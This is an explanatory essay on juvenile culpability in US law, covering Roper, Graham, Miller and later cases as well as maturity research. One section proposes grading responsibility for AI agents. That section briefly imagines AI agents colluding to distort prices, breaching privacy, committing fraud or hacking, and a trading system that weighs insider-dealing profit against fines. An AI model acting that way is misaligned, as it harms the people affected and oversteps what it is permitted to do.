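# Juvenile justice, developmental science and graded responsibility for AI agents

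## How the law ties blame to capacity, and why the idea is applied to AI agents

Juvenile justice is the branch of law that deals with children and teenagers who commit crimes. Much of it depends on culpability, which is how much blame a person deserves for a wrongful act, and on the belief that a person who is still growing up usually deserves less. Since 2005 the US Supreme Court has struck down the harshest sentences for offenders under eighteen, relying partly on developmental science, which studies how judgment, self-control and the brain change between childhood and adulthood. Some writers on artificial intelligence now suggest grading responsibility in a similar way for AI agents, software systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision and can do harm in the process. The juvenile law is centuries older than the science and began with two age thresholds.

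### The infancy rules and the juvenile court

Under the English common law, the judge-made law that the American states adopted, a child below seven could not commit a crime. Courts presumed that so young a child could not form criminal intent, and no evidence could overturn the presumption. For children between seven and fourteen, the prosecution could rebut the presumption, but it needed "very strong and pregnant evidence", an old phrase quoted in *Excuse* (Hertz, 2002), that the child could judge between good and evil and understood the act. The Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1797 explained that one boy of eleven may have as much cunning as another of fourteen, so guilt depends less on "years and days" than on the strength of the child's understanding. At fourteen, a youth counted as an adult and faced an adult's punishment, as *Blaming Youth* (Scott and Steinberg, 2003) explains.

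It was hard to prove that a child understood what he had done. In *Law v. Commonwealth* (1881), a jury had convicted a boy one month short of twelve of helping his elder brother in a sexual assault. The only direct evidence about his capacity was that he had average discretion for his age. The Supreme Court of Virginia set the verdict aside because the presumption of incapacity already rests on what an average child of that age understands, so proof that a boy is average can't rebut it. The prosecution had to show that this boy grasped the nature of his act and its consequences. The judges accepted that conduct could be evidence of this, and cited an old English case in which a ten-year-old killed a companion and hid. He was hanged on the ground that hiding showed he knew good from evil. That inference looks weak today, since a child may hide only because he fears a beating.

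In 1899 Illinois opened the first juvenile court, in Chicago. Its founders proposed that the state care for children instead of punishing them, and that children in return give up the protections of a criminal trial. Mack, who championed the court, complained in *The Juvenile Court* (1909) that criminal courts tried to find out only whether a boy had committed the crime, when they should have been working out what was best for him. Mack added that if the common law could set the age of responsibility at seven, a legislature could raise it to sixteen or eighteen. In the legal theory set out by the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Gault* (1967), the state acted as *parens patriae*, a substitute parent, toward a child who had a right "not to liberty but to custody", so the proceedings were civil and the rules of criminal procedure did not apply. By 1967 the justices had concluded that many children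 were getting neither the care they had been promised nor the protections of a criminal trial.

The reformers had dropped the old test of capacity. Scott and Steinberg observe that the juvenile court's founders took little interest in whether immaturity reduces responsibility and declared all delinquents to be innocent children. According to Hertz, by 2002 most state courts that had ruled on the question had held that the infancy defense did not apply in juvenile court, because its purpose was to shield children from adult penalties. From the late 1980s, when the public stopped seeing young offenders as innocent children, legislatures began treating many of them as adults and sent them to adult courts. In 2001 a Florida judge sentenced Lionel Tate, aged fourteen, to life in prison without the possibility of parole for killing a six-year-old when he was twelve. Neither approach had a category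 between blameless child and full adult.

### Three questions about one act

Public argument about cases like Tate's tends to confuse how blameworthy the act was with whether the accused can take part in a trial and whether the accused must pay for the harm. Suppose a boy sets fire to a barn at thirteen and comes to trial at sixteen. His blame depends on what he understood and could control at thirteen, while his adjudicative competence is his ability at sixteen to understand the proceedings and help in his defense. Civil law determines whether he owes the farmer for the barn, and the farmer need not show that the boy deserves punishment. If the claim is for negligence, the court compares the boy with a careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. The farmer may win and still recover little, because a judgment is worth only what the boy or an insurer can pay.

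How much blame a young person deserves and whether he is competent to stand trial are separate questions. A judge who finds a fourteen-year-old fit for trial has not found him as culpable as an adult, and a boy too confused to follow his trial may still have known that arson was wrong. In *Juveniles in the Justice System*, the psychologist Laurence Steinberg (2023) lists culpability, competence to stand trial and response to treatment as different things that immaturity might affect. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, likewise treat reduced blame and the ability to take part in proceedings as separate reasons for caution with the young.

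### Excuse and mitigation

Criminal law can respond to reduced blame with an excuse, which removes liability, or with mitigation, which lowers the punishment but leaves the person liable. *Less Guilty by Reason of Adolescence* (Steinberg and Scott, 2003) describes an excuse as an all-or-nothing judgment and mitigation as a matter of degree.

In a scenario adapted from *Blaming Youth*, a fifteen-year-old is out with friends when one of them suggests robbing a convenience store. He has mixed feelings but goes along. If a friend had put a gun to his head, he might have the excuse of duress and go free. But no one did, and he knew that robbery was wrong and could see the clerk was frightened, so he is guilty. Buss, reviewing Scott and Steinberg's later work, reports their view that teenage offenders rarely lack the ability to understand a crime's immediate harm or its wrongfulness, which is why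 the law can blame them in a way that it cannot blame a small child. The remaining question is how much to punish him. *Less Guilty by Reason of Adolescence* finds the usual public debate on this confused, because people assume that the only alternative to an adult sentence is no sentence.

The case for mitigation starts from proportionality, the principle that punishment should fit the offender's blame as well as the harm. A robbed store clerk suffers the same fright whatever the robber's age, so any reduction in punishment has to be based on facts about the robber. Steinberg and Scott sort the mitigating facts that criminal courts already accept for adults into three categories, and argue that the typical adolescent qualifies under all three.

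One is a weakened capacity to decide. By fifteen or sixteen, the boy's cognitive capacity, his ability to reason and process information in calm conditions, may be close to an adult's. His psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain himself, resist pressure and weigh the future, lags behind. Outside the store, he worries a great deal about losing his friends and very little about being arrested, and he does not think of a way to back out.

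Outside pressure also reduces blame. Courts punish an adult less when circumstances would have pushed an ordinary person into the same act. Scott and Steinberg argue that living in a rough neighborhood reduces a fifteen-year-old robber's blame more than an adult's, because the adult is legally free to leave, whereas the fifteen-year-old depends on his parents for money and is bound by law to his home and school.

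The remaining ground for leniency is character. An adult with a clean record often gets a lighter sentence because the crime seems out of character. A teenager's character is still forming, and most boys who break the law in their teens stop by early adulthood. This seems the weakest ground in an individual case, because a small group of young offenders keep committing crimes as adults, and a single robbery at fifteen is poor evidence of whether a boy belongs to that group. Legal theorists also dispute whether character should count at all. Some hold that blame depends only on the capacity for rational choice and a fair opportunity to obey the law, and they worry that considering character invites open-ended judgment of a person's whole life. Scott and Steinberg don't take sides, because the typical adolescent is less culpable under either theory.

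Judges mostly apply mitigation at sentencing, within limits that legislatures set. The Eighth Amendment to the Constitution limits the legislatures in turn. It forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and the Supreme Court has read it to rule out some sentences as too severe for the young. In 1988 the Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before age sixteen, and in 2005 it extended the bar to crimes committed before eighteen. Every state also has its own constitution, many with a differently worded clause on punishment, and the state's highest court has the final say on what that clause means. That court can therefore forbid a sentence that the Eighth Amendment permits, but it cannot allow one that the amendment forbids.

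### AI agents and the senses of accountability

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with limited human supervision. A simple image generator is not an agent, because it stops after producing a picture. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of an agent that might search the web, combine what it finds, write code and hand part of the job to another AI system. *Law-Following AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for systems that perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. It warns that such systems could increasingly do things that would be illegal if a human did them. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person, but the technical definition requires neither legal authority nor legal personhood, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out.

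A legal person is an entity, such as a human or a corporation, that the law treats as able to hold rights or bear duties in its own name. Under current law an AI system is property. According to *Operational Agency*, it holds no rights and bears no duties, so it incurs no direct liability. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes declaring that AI is not a legal person. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) interprets those statutes as a reaction to the lack of any graduated status between thing and person. That may be right, although a legislature could know of intermediate options and still not want them.

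An AI agent can still do what the criminal law prohibits. The criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli separates three kinds of bad conduct by AI agents in *A Criminology of Machines* (2025). In this scheme, two agents that jointly distort prices in an online market without breaking any explicit rule are deviant, an agent that systematically breaches privacy regulations acts unlawfully, and one that commits fraud or breaks into a computer system acts criminally. The label "criminal" describes the conduct and does not mean that a court could convict the software.

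A demand that an AI agent be "accountable" can mean several things. One is moral blame, the judgment that the agent deserves censure for what it did. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets the threshold for moral agency so high that probably no AI system meets it. Skill at tasks does not establish moral agency. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) distinguishes agency as a capability from the moral autonomy that Kantian philosophy requires of a person, and a system could have a great deal of the first with none of the second. Fluent speech is even weaker evidence of moral agency. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) compares crediting an algorithm with intent because it sounds human to granting legal standing to an eloquent parrot.

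They may instead mean legal liability, where a court can impose a penalty or order payment. This does not have to depend on moral blame. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, imagines a trading system that weighs the profit from insider dealing against the expected fine. Raising the fine, or threatening to disable the system, would change its calculation even if it had no sense of guilt. To the objection that people made the system and so people should pay, Kurki replies that programmers often cannot predict what a learning system will do, and that courts can hold them liable as well as the system. A fine also requires the system to own something, which it cannot do if it is itself property.

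The third meaning is practical answerability, or whether anyone can identify the agent, find out what it did, stop it, and reach somebody who will put things right. Much of what this requires does not exist. *Law at the Speed of AI* summarizes work by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who note that AI agents have no system of identity and registration. They describe two ways to make agents accountable. One is to tie each agent to a legally responsible human, which requires no judgment about the agent's mind. The other is to give the agent legal personhood, along with assets that a court could seize.

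Juvenile mitigation is mainly about moral blame. A court reduces a fifteen-year-old's sentence because he deserves less punishment. The case for holding AI agents accountable is weakest at present when accountability means moral blame, and a lesson from juvenile law will not automatically apply to liability or answerability.

### Children, animals, employees and the graded proposal

American courts usually meet a new kind of case by comparing it with an old one, and writers on AI have suggested several comparisons. In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, Scherer (2016) compares AI systems to animals. If a farmer's pet wolf kills a neighbor's chickens, the farmer must pay, however tame the wolf had seemed. If a pet Chihuahua kills them, the neighbor generally has to show that the owner knew this dog was dangerous. Courts might treat autonomous weapons like the wolf and systems with a proven safety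 record like the Chihuahua. An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2026) describes a "Canine Agentic Framework" built on the same idea, with a spectrum of agents from Pomeranians to wolves. Writers also compare AI systems to employees. Scherer would have owners take care in choosing and supervising an AI system, as employers must with staff. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, draws on *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work.

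Both comparisons hold a human liable and leave the AI system's own legal status unchanged. The comparison with children goes further. In Scherer's version, the owner answers for the system as a parent might, and the system starts with very limited rights and gains more as it "matures". This suggests an idea that can be called capacity-graded responsibility, in which the blame or liability an AI agent bears should rise with its measured capacities. Under this proposal, the agent's rights should rise as well.

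Lawyers have materials for building such a scale. Kurki treats legal personhood as a bundle of separable items, such as owning property, making contracts, suing and bearing duties. Kurki's range runs from pure tools to sane adult humans. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) uses the same theory to examine partial legal capacity, an idea from German civil law. Separable items can be handed out unfairly, which is one reason to tie rights to responsibilities. Kurki gives the example of American slaves, who had duties but hardly any rights. Courts could punish them for crimes, and owners could sell them.

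AI agents differ from children in ways that affect the whole scheme of graded responsibility. A court that mitigates a fifteen-year-old's sentence starts from full adult responsibility and reduces it, whereas an AI agent starts as property with no responsibility, so any grading would have to add some. Children also have rights before they have duties, since the law protects an infant years before anyone can prosecute it. And legislatures can use age as a rough stand-in for maturity because most people mature at a similar rate. A court could infer almost nothing about an AI system's judgment or self-restraint from the number of months since its release, so somebody would have to decide which capacities matter and measure them directly.

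## Choosing which features of youth reduce blame: Roper, Graham and Miller

American courts draw the features of youth that they treat as reducing blame mainly from *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ended the death penalty for crimes committed before age eighteen. In two cases from the late 1980s, the justices had split over whether their own view of teenagers' blame should count under the Eighth Amendment.

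### Thompson and Stanford

*Thompson v. Oklahoma* (1988) concerned a boy who had killed at fifteen. Justice Stevens wrote for a plurality of four justices, one short of a majority. They looked first at national practice. Every death penalty state that had set a minimum age had set it at sixteen or higher, and the last execution for a crime by someone younger had taken place in 1948. They then argued that the reasons society does not trust a fifteen-year-old with an adult's privileges also make him less blameworthy than an adult. They added that hardly any teenager weighs the chance of execution before he kills. Justice O'Connor supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds. Stevens thought the conclusion about blame too obvious to need much explanation, and Steinberg and Scott point out that he did not rely on research into adolescents' capacities.

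A year later, in *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989), the Court voted five to four to let states execute offenders who had killed at sixteen or seventeen. Of the 37 states with a death penalty, 22 allowed it for sixteen-year-olds and 25 for seventeen-year-olds, so the majority saw no national consensus against it. Justice Scalia and three others also said that the justices' own opinion of the punishment should play no part. O'Connor, again the fifth vote, disagreed. If judges may only count state laws, evidence about adolescents can't change the outcome until legislators have acted on it.

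The Court rejected Scalia's view in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), which barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. The majority counted the states that banned such executions but also used its own judgment, and reasoned that a person can know right from wrong and still deserve less blame because of an impairment. Christopher Simmons, a Missouri prisoner, argued that this reasoning also applied to young people. The Missouri Supreme Court agreed and set aside his death sentence, although *Stanford* was still the law.

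### Three features and what they do

Simmons was seventeen and in high school when he told two friends, aged fifteen and sixteen, that he wanted to murder someone. He proposed to break into a house, tie up a victim and throw the victim off a bridge, and he assured them that they could "get away with it" because they were minors. The sixteen-year-old backed out on the night of the crime. Simmons and the other boy broke into the home of Shirley Crook, bound her with duct tape and electrical wire, and threw her from a railroad bridge into a river, where she drowned. At the sentencing hearing, Simmons's lawyer asked the jurors to consider his age. The prosecutor replied, "Seventeen years old. Isn't that scary?" and the jurors recommended the death penalty.

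The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Simmons by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, began by noting that thirty states prohibited the juvenile death penalty. Twelve of them had no death penalty, and the other eighteen exempted juveniles. Only three states had executed anyone in the past ten years for a crime committed as a juvenile. Since *Stanford*, five states had abandoned the juvenile death penalty and none had reinstated it. Kennedy then named three general differences between juveniles and adults.

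He began with immaturity. Adolescents act recklessly and without thinking more often than adults do, which is partly why almost every state keeps people under eighteen from voting or serving on juries. Immaturity weakens the case for retribution, the idea that an offender should suffer what he deserves, because a rash act by someone still learning self-control is less reprehensible than the same act by an adult. Most of the argument about deterrence also rests on immaturity, since a boy who doesn't think ahead is unlikely to be put off by a distant penalty. Recklessness also usually fades with age, which gives some reason to expect reform.

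The second difference was that juveniles are more easily swayed by bad influences and have less control over their surroundings. Kennedy applied this to retribution, reasoning that a juvenile has a better claim than an adult to be forgiven for failing to escape a bad environment. He did not separately connect outside pressure with deterrence, but a sentence years away may deter a boy less when his friends are standing beside him, waiting for his answer. This pressure also tends to ease when he grows up and can choose where to live and with whom.

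Kennedy's last point was that a juvenile's character is less fixed than an adult's, so even a terrible crime is weak evidence of an "irretrievably depraved character". This affects what the offender deserves but has little to do with deterrence. Of the three points, it is the strongest reason to expect that he will change.

The Court's conclusion on retribution followed from a comparison it had made in *Atkins*. The law reserves execution for the worst murderers, so the average adult murderer is not culpable enough to receive it. A group less culpable than adults therefore should not receive it either. On deterrence, Missouri's lawyer acknowledged that nobody could show a clear effect on juveniles. Kennedy added that any loss of deterrence would be small, because life without parole was already a severe sentence for a young person.

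Kennedy wanted a flat rule, not just an instruction that juries take youth seriously, because he feared that the brutality of a murder would overwhelm any argument from youth. The prosecutor in this case had even used Simmons's age against him. Kennedy also doubted that anyone could pick out the rare juvenile who was beyond reform. Psychiatrists do not diagnose antisocial personality disorder in patients under eighteen, and he saw no reason to ask jurors for a graver judgment. He drew the line at eighteen because society already does so for many purposes, though he admitted that some people mature earlier and others never do.

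### The theory of mitigation

Kennedy cited Steinberg and Scott on outside pressure, on delinquency that passes with age and on the difficulty of diagnosis. His three features match, one for one, their three grounds for mitigating an adult's sentence: weakened capacity, outside pressure and character. Scott, Grisso and colleagues (2015), in *The Supreme Court and the Transformation of Juvenile Sentencing*, note that the justices never made this connection explicit. The connection strengthens the argument for mitigation a good deal, because teenagers differ from adults in many ways and a critic could fairly ask why these three differences should reduce punishment and others should not. Under Steinberg and Scott's theory, a feature of youth counts if the law would already treat something like it as mitigating in an adult.

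The adult grounds for reducing blame need some adjustment to fit teenagers. Where courts ask how an ordinary person would have responded to pressure, Steinberg and Scott would ask about an ordinary adolescent, who may lash out after less provocation or go along with a crime under a weaker threat. An adult who claims that a crime was out of character has to show that his settled character is good. A teenager can't show this because his character hasn't settled, but his crime, like that adult's, doesn't come from a settled bad character.

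A harder case for the theory is an adult who resembles a teenager, such as a thirty-year-old robber who is as impulsive and easily led as a typical fifteen-year-old. Steinberg and Scott would generally punish him in full, because in an adult these traits are probably permanent and part of who he is. But if poor self-control reduces blame by weakening the capacity to decide, he seems to have the same claim to reduced blame as the teenager. Steinberg and Scott accept such claims from adults with mental illness or an intellectual disability. Their answer relies on character, the ground that legal theorists dispute most.

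Steinberg and Scott also argued for a flat rule before Kennedy did. The psychologist Terrie Moffitt had found that the few young offenders who continue as adults commit much the same crimes in adolescence as the many who stop, so a court cannot tell from the crime which kind of offender it is dealing with. Steinberg and Scott worried that judges and juries would rely instead on irrelevant things, such as whether the defendant looked childlike. They cited evidence that decision-makers give less weight to immaturity when the offender belongs to a racial minority.

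Steinberg and Scott acknowledged in 2003 that the link between brain development and decision-making was "indirect and suggestive", and that too little research had compared adolescents with adults under real pressure. They recommended caution until better data arrived, especially where a life was at stake. That is a good argument against execution, because nobody can correct the mistake afterward. The argument gets weaker as sentences get lighter, and Steinberg and Scott accepted that the state must lock up the small group of repeat offenders who do the most harm.

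### The case against a fixed rule

O'Connor's dissent in *Roper* is the more damaging of the two because she accepted so much of Kennedy's reasoning. She agreed that juveniles as a class are less mature than adults and less to blame. In her view this showed only that the average seventeen-year-old murderer is less culpable than the average adult murderer. Some could still be as culpable as the adults whom states may execute, and she thought Simmons was. He had planned the killing well in advance, and his remark about getting away with it suggested that he had thought about punishment, which Kennedy supposed teenagers do not do.

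She also rejected the comparison with *Atkins*. The law defines intellectual disability by the impairments that reduce blame, so everyone in the group has them. Age is a much less reliable guide to maturity, and many seventeen-year-olds are more mature than the average young adult. She would have left the matter to juries, required to give youth its proper weight. Arizona already had a version of this, since its supreme court required an individual assessment of a juvenile's maturity at the time of the crime.

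Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Thomas, attacked the majority's count of states and its use of science. Only eighteen of the states with a death penalty, or 47 percent, exempted offenders under eighteen. Adding the twelve states without a death penalty was, he wrote, like including the Amish in a poll about electric cars. He objected that nobody had tested the studies in a trial and that the majority had picked the ones it liked. The American Psychological Association now told the Court that people under eighteen could not take full moral responsibility for their decisions. Scalia pointed out that in a 1990 abortion case the Association had argued that fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds reason about moral dilemmas much as adults do. He also said the studies dealt with ordinary teenage risk-taking, not premeditated murder.

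Steinberg and Scott answered the charge of inconsistency by pointing out that the research behind the abortion argument tested cognitive capacity, using hypothetical problems given to adolescents in calm conditions. They argued that crimes usually happen in groups and in the heat of the moment, when psychosocial maturity matters more. This is a fair answer for most juvenile crime, but it does not fit Simmons well, because he discussed his plan with friends beforehand and led the others. If his sentence was wrong, the better reason is Kennedy's worry that jurors would make mistakes. The flat rule would be unnecessary if jurors could reliably identify the exceptional seventeen-year-old, and O'Connor complained that the majority had no real evidence that they couldn't. The prosecutor's closing speech, which she called troubling, was some evidence, but it came from only one trial.

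Both dissents ended with the question of who should decide, which research on adolescents could not settle. O'Connor said that as a legislator she would be inclined to support a minimum age of eighteen, but as a judge she thought the choice belonged to elected representatives until a real consensus had formed. Scalia asked by what right nine lawyers presumed to be the nation's conscience. The majority answered that the Eighth Amendment exists to limit what legislatures may do.

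### Graham and sentences of life without parole

*Graham v. Florida* (2010) extended *Roper*'s reasoning from execution to imprisonment. Terrance Graham was sixteen when he took part in an attempted robbery of a restaurant in Jacksonville. He pleaded guilty and received probation. The judge later found that he had violated probation at seventeen by joining in an armed home robbery, and sentenced him to life. Because Florida had abolished parole, this meant life without parole. Six justices voted to overturn the sentence. Five of them held that no state may impose life without parole on a juvenile for a crime other than homicide. Chief Justice Roberts opposed a general ban but thought the sentence excessive in Graham's case.

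The majority reasoned that the culpability of a juvenile who neither kills nor intends to kill is "twice diminished", by his age and by the nature of his crime. It also had to consider incapacitation and rehabilitation, two purposes of punishment that hardly arise with execution. Incapacitation means keeping a dangerous person away from the public. Doing so for life assumes that the offender will always be dangerous, and the majority thought no judge could know that about a teenager. Life without parole also gives up on rehabilitation altogether. This part of the reasoning depends mostly on the third feature from *Roper*, unformed character. A state need not promise a young offender release, but it must give him "some meaningful opportunity" to earn it by showing that he has matured.

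Before *Graham*, the Court had used categorical bans only in death penalty cases. *The Youth Discount* describes *Graham* as a repudiation of the view that "death is different". The justices reasoned that life without parole resembles execution because it takes away any hope of release, and that a sixteen-year-old will serve more years under it than a fifty-year-old. Thirty-nine jurisdictions allowed the sentence, which weakened the case for a ban, so the justices relied on how seldom courts imposed it. Only 123 prisoners nationwide were serving life without parole for non-homicide crimes committed as juveniles, and more than half were in one state.

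### Miller and its five factors

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) dealt with two boys who committed their crimes at fourteen. Kuntrell Jackson went with two others to rob a video store in Arkansas and learned on the way that one of them had a shotgun. He waited outside for most of the robbery, then went in, and his companion shot the clerk. Evan Miller and a friend, Colby Smith, spent an evening in Alabama smoking marijuana and drinking with a neighbor, Cole Cannon. When Cannon passed out, Miller stole his wallet. Cannon woke as Miller was putting it back and grabbed him by the throat. Smith hit Cannon with a baseball bat, and then Miller took the bat and beat him repeatedly. The boys later set fire to the trailer, and Cannon died of his injuries and smoke inhalation. In both cases, state law required a sentence of life without parole.

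Justice Kagan's majority opinion in *Miller* joined two lines of cases. *Roper* and *Graham* had established that juveniles are generally less culpable. The other line had forbidden mandatory death sentences, on the ground that a court must consider the individual offender before sentencing him to death. Since *Graham* had compared life without parole for a juvenile to a death sentence, Kagan concluded that a court must do the same before imposing that sentence on a juvenile. The ruling prohibited only laws that made the sentence automatic, so courts could still impose it for murder. A hearing at which a court weighs an offender's youth before deciding on life without parole is now called a *Miller* hearing.

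Kagan listed what a court cannot consider when a sentence is automatic, and lawyers read her list as five factors. The facts of Miller's case are relevant to each one.

1. *The offender's age and its usual features, such as rashness and a failure to foresee consequences.* Miller was fourteen. The beating began in a sudden struggle, which suggests impulse. Going back to burn the trailer and hide the evidence suggests some calculation.
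2. *The family and home, which a child usually can't leave.* Miller's stepfather abused him, and his mother was addicted to alcohol and drugs. He had been in and out of foster care and had tried to kill himself four times, the first time at six.
3. *The circumstances of the crime, including the offender's part in it and any pressure from family or friends.* Miller was high and drunk, in the company of an adult who had joined in. But he did most of the beating, and before the last blow he told Cannon that he was God and had come to take his life.
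4. *The disadvantages of youth in dealing with police, prosecutors and his own lawyer.* The evidence here is indirect. Smith pleaded guilty to a lesser offense and testified against Miller, who went to trial.
5. *The possibility of rehabilitation.* Miller's record consisted of two instances of truancy and one of minor criminal mischief.

Kagan had no doubt that Miller deserved severe punishment, but she did not say what his sentence should be. The second and fifth factors favor him strongly, while the third mostly counts against him. She did not say how to weigh or combine the factors, so a judge who cares most about Miller's home and one who cares most about the killing could reach opposite results. The factors mostly favor Jackson. He fired no shot, and the state did not argue that he meant the clerk to die. Justice Breyer added in a concurring opinion that life without parole was forbidden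 unless there was a finding that Jackson had killed or intended to kill.

Alabama and Arkansas replied that judges already consider youth when they decide whether to move a case to adult court. Kagan answered that many transfers are automatic, and that a judge who has a choice makes it early, with little information. The choice is also limited, because juvenile systems often have to release offenders by age twenty-one. A judge may have to pick between a few years in custody and life without parole when the right sentence lies in between.

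The U.S. Supreme Court divided five to four. Roberts, writing for the dissenters, took the word "unusual" in the Eighth Amendment literally and did not see how it could describe such a common punishment. Some 2,500 prisoners were serving life without parole for murders they had committed before turning eighteen. More than 2,000 of them had been sentenced under mandatory laws, and the federal government and 28 states had such laws. Kagan answered that many states had probably never considered whether juveniles should get this sentence, because one statute sent them to adult court and another, written for adults, fixed the penalty. That seems doubtful, since courts had imposed the sentence two thousand times.

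Roberts also accused the majority of going back on its word. Kennedy had assured states in *Roper* that life without parole would remain as a deterrent, and seven years later the Court told them they could not guarantee that sentence even for the worst murders. Roberts saw no clear stopping point, because if juveniles must always be sentenced differently from adults, the same principle could end every mandatory sentence for them, or even their trial as adults. Scott and colleagues agree that the principle is general but welcome this, since the same immaturity affects teenagers who commit lesser crimes. Justice Alito wrote separately that fourteen-year-olds made misleading test cases because most murderers under eighteen are close to adulthood. He argued that the ruling would also protect a boy of seventeen and a half who bombed a crowded mall.

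### What a judge must find: Montgomery and Jones

The Court did not say in *Miller* whether the ruling applied to people whose cases had ended years earlier. In *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016) it held that it did. Henry Montgomery had killed a deputy sheriff in 1963, when he was seventeen. New rules of procedure usually do not reopen old cases, but rules that bar a punishment for a class of people do. To place *Miller* in the second category, the majority had to interpret it as more than a requirement to hold a hearing. The majority now said that life without parole was disproportionate for "all but the rarest of children", those whose crimes reflect "irreparable corruption".

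*Jones v. Mississippi* (2021) held that a judge need not find a young offender permanently incorrigible, meaning beyond any hope of reform, before sentencing him to life without parole, even if only the irreparably corrupt may receive that sentence. Brett Jones had stabbed his grandfather to death at fifteen. After *Miller*, a Mississippi judge who was free to choose a lighter sentence gave him life without parole again, without making that finding. The justices upheld the sentence six to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that it is enough for the judge to have discretion to consider youth and impose a lesser sentence. He relied on a passage in *Montgomery* saying that *Miller* had not required a formal finding. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, accused the majority of gutting *Miller* and *Montgomery*.

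The two positions are hard to reconcile. A limit on who may receive a punishment does little for a prisoner if no court has to decide whether it applies to him. Still, *Jones* has some justification. The Court had stressed since *Roper* that even experts struggle to tell passing immaturity from permanent corruption, and a finding that nobody can make reliably may not protect anyone. But the same doubt is a reason to abolish the sentence for juveniles, and Kavanaugh noted that states remained free to do that.

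### Eads and very long terms of years

Michigan has gone further under its own constitution, which forbids "cruel or unusual" punishment, while the Eighth Amendment forbids punishments that are "cruel and unusual". James Eads was sixteen when he committed second-degree murder in 1992. The sentencing guidelines suggested a minimum of 12 to 25 years, or a life sentence with a chance of parole after 10 or 15. Prosecutors asked for 60 to 120 years, and the judge imposed 50 to 75, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Michigan Supreme Court Strikes Down Excessive Sentences for Youth* (2026). None of the federal rulings plainly covered his sentence, because it was neither death nor, formally, life without parole.

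In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down Eads's sentence by six votes to one. Much of the argument rested on a comparison with first-degree murder, a more serious crime for which a juvenile in Michigan normally receives a minimum of 25 to 40 years. That juvenile would go before the parole board at least ten years earlier than Eads. The majority also noted that a prisoner in Eads's position might die before his first parole hearing. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *People v. Eads* (2026), the court found the sentence out of step with national trends and of little use for rehabilitation, and it applied the ruling to old cases. The Criminal Defense Newsletter's *Michigan Supreme Court sentencing decisions, term 2025-2026* (2026) adds that the judges meant the ruling to cover offenders up to the age of twenty.

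The comparison with first-degree murder is persuasive, and it avoids some of the problems in the federal cases because a court can see that a lesser crime has drawn a heavier sentence without deciding whether Eads, at sixteen, was beyond reform. The comparison works only where the legislature has set a lower range for the worse crime, as Michigan's did in response to *Miller*. Justice Zahra, the lone dissenter, thought that procedural rules barred Eads's claim and that the sentence was constitutional in any case. He called the decision the latest part of a "full-scale assault" on the sentencing of juveniles and young adults. The majority declined to say how many years amount to a life sentence in practice, so Michigan courts will have to decide that when prisoners with minimum terms somewhat below fifty years bring claims.

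## Measuring maturity: behavioral experiments, brain imaging and their critics

Researchers can test Kennedy's claims in *Roper* that juveniles are rash and easily led. They usually give the same tasks to people of different ages and look for the age at which scores stop improving. Some also scan participants' brains during the tasks. The age they find depends on the tasks and on whether participants are calm or frightened, alone or among friends.

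### The maturity gap in eleven countries

For *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. Most earlier research had come from Western countries, and the researchers wanted to know whether the results of Steinberg's 2009 American study would hold elsewhere. Staff recruited city residents through flyers, newspaper advertisements and word of mouth, aiming for at least sixty people in each of seven age groups in every country. Participants worked through the tasks one at a time on a computer in a two-hour session.

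Three tasks that involved no temptation or risk measured cognitive capacity. Participants repeated strings of digits in reverse order, and their score was the longest string they got right. A working-memory task tested how accurately they could hold information in mind for a short time. They also produced as many words as they could in one minute.

Psychosocial maturity is harder to measure, and the team combined four scores. The first came from a questionnaire about resisting peer influence, with questions such as whether people go along with friends to keep them happy. The second came from choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later, which show how much a person discounts delayed rewards. The third came from a version of the Iowa gambling task, a card game in which some decks offer big wins but lose money in the long run. It measured how much players cut back on those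 decks as they gained experience. The fourth was how long players paused before their first move in the Tower of London, a puzzle about rearranging objects to match a pattern. The researchers treated a longer pause as a sign of restraint, though it could also be a sign of confusion.

Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply from age ten and changed little after sixteen, while psychosocial maturity was still rising after eighteen. They call this difference a "maturity gap" and argue for two legal age lines. One, perhaps at sixteen, would cover decisions that people can make calmly and without pressure. The other, at eighteen or later, would cover situations in which haste, strong emotion or coercion may impair their judgment.

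The gap is less clear in the detailed results. Across the whole sample, psychosocial scores rose in a straight line from age ten to thirty, without leveling off at an adult level, so the combined data give no basis for choosing eighteen, twenty-one or any other age as the start of maturity. The age trend also explained only about 9 percent of the variation in scores, so many fifteen-year-olds must have outscored people ten years older.

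The results also differed by country. Cognitive capacity followed much the same path everywhere except Jordan. American psychosocial scores rose through the teens and leveled off in the twenties, as the theory predicts. In Colombia they rose until the mid-twenties and then fell, and in Jordan and Kenya they had no significant relation to age. *Coming of Age* (Icenogle, 2018), a dissertation on the same data, reported that in some countries self-control reached adult levels no later than reasoning did. It recommended separate legal ages "at least in the U.S." and left it unclear whether other countries should act on the results. The 2019 article states the recommendation more generally, which seems a mistake given the results from Jordan and Kenya. Either self-control develops differently there or the tasks do not measure the same thing in every culture, and both possibilities are reasons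 for a Kenyan legislator to be careful.

The design has two other limits. The researchers compared different people at each age instead of following the same people over time, so some of the differences may be due to generation and not age. They also tested everyone alone and in calm conditions, although the theory is that immaturity matters most when people are afraid or with friends. To test that theory, researchers have to create those pressures in the laboratory.

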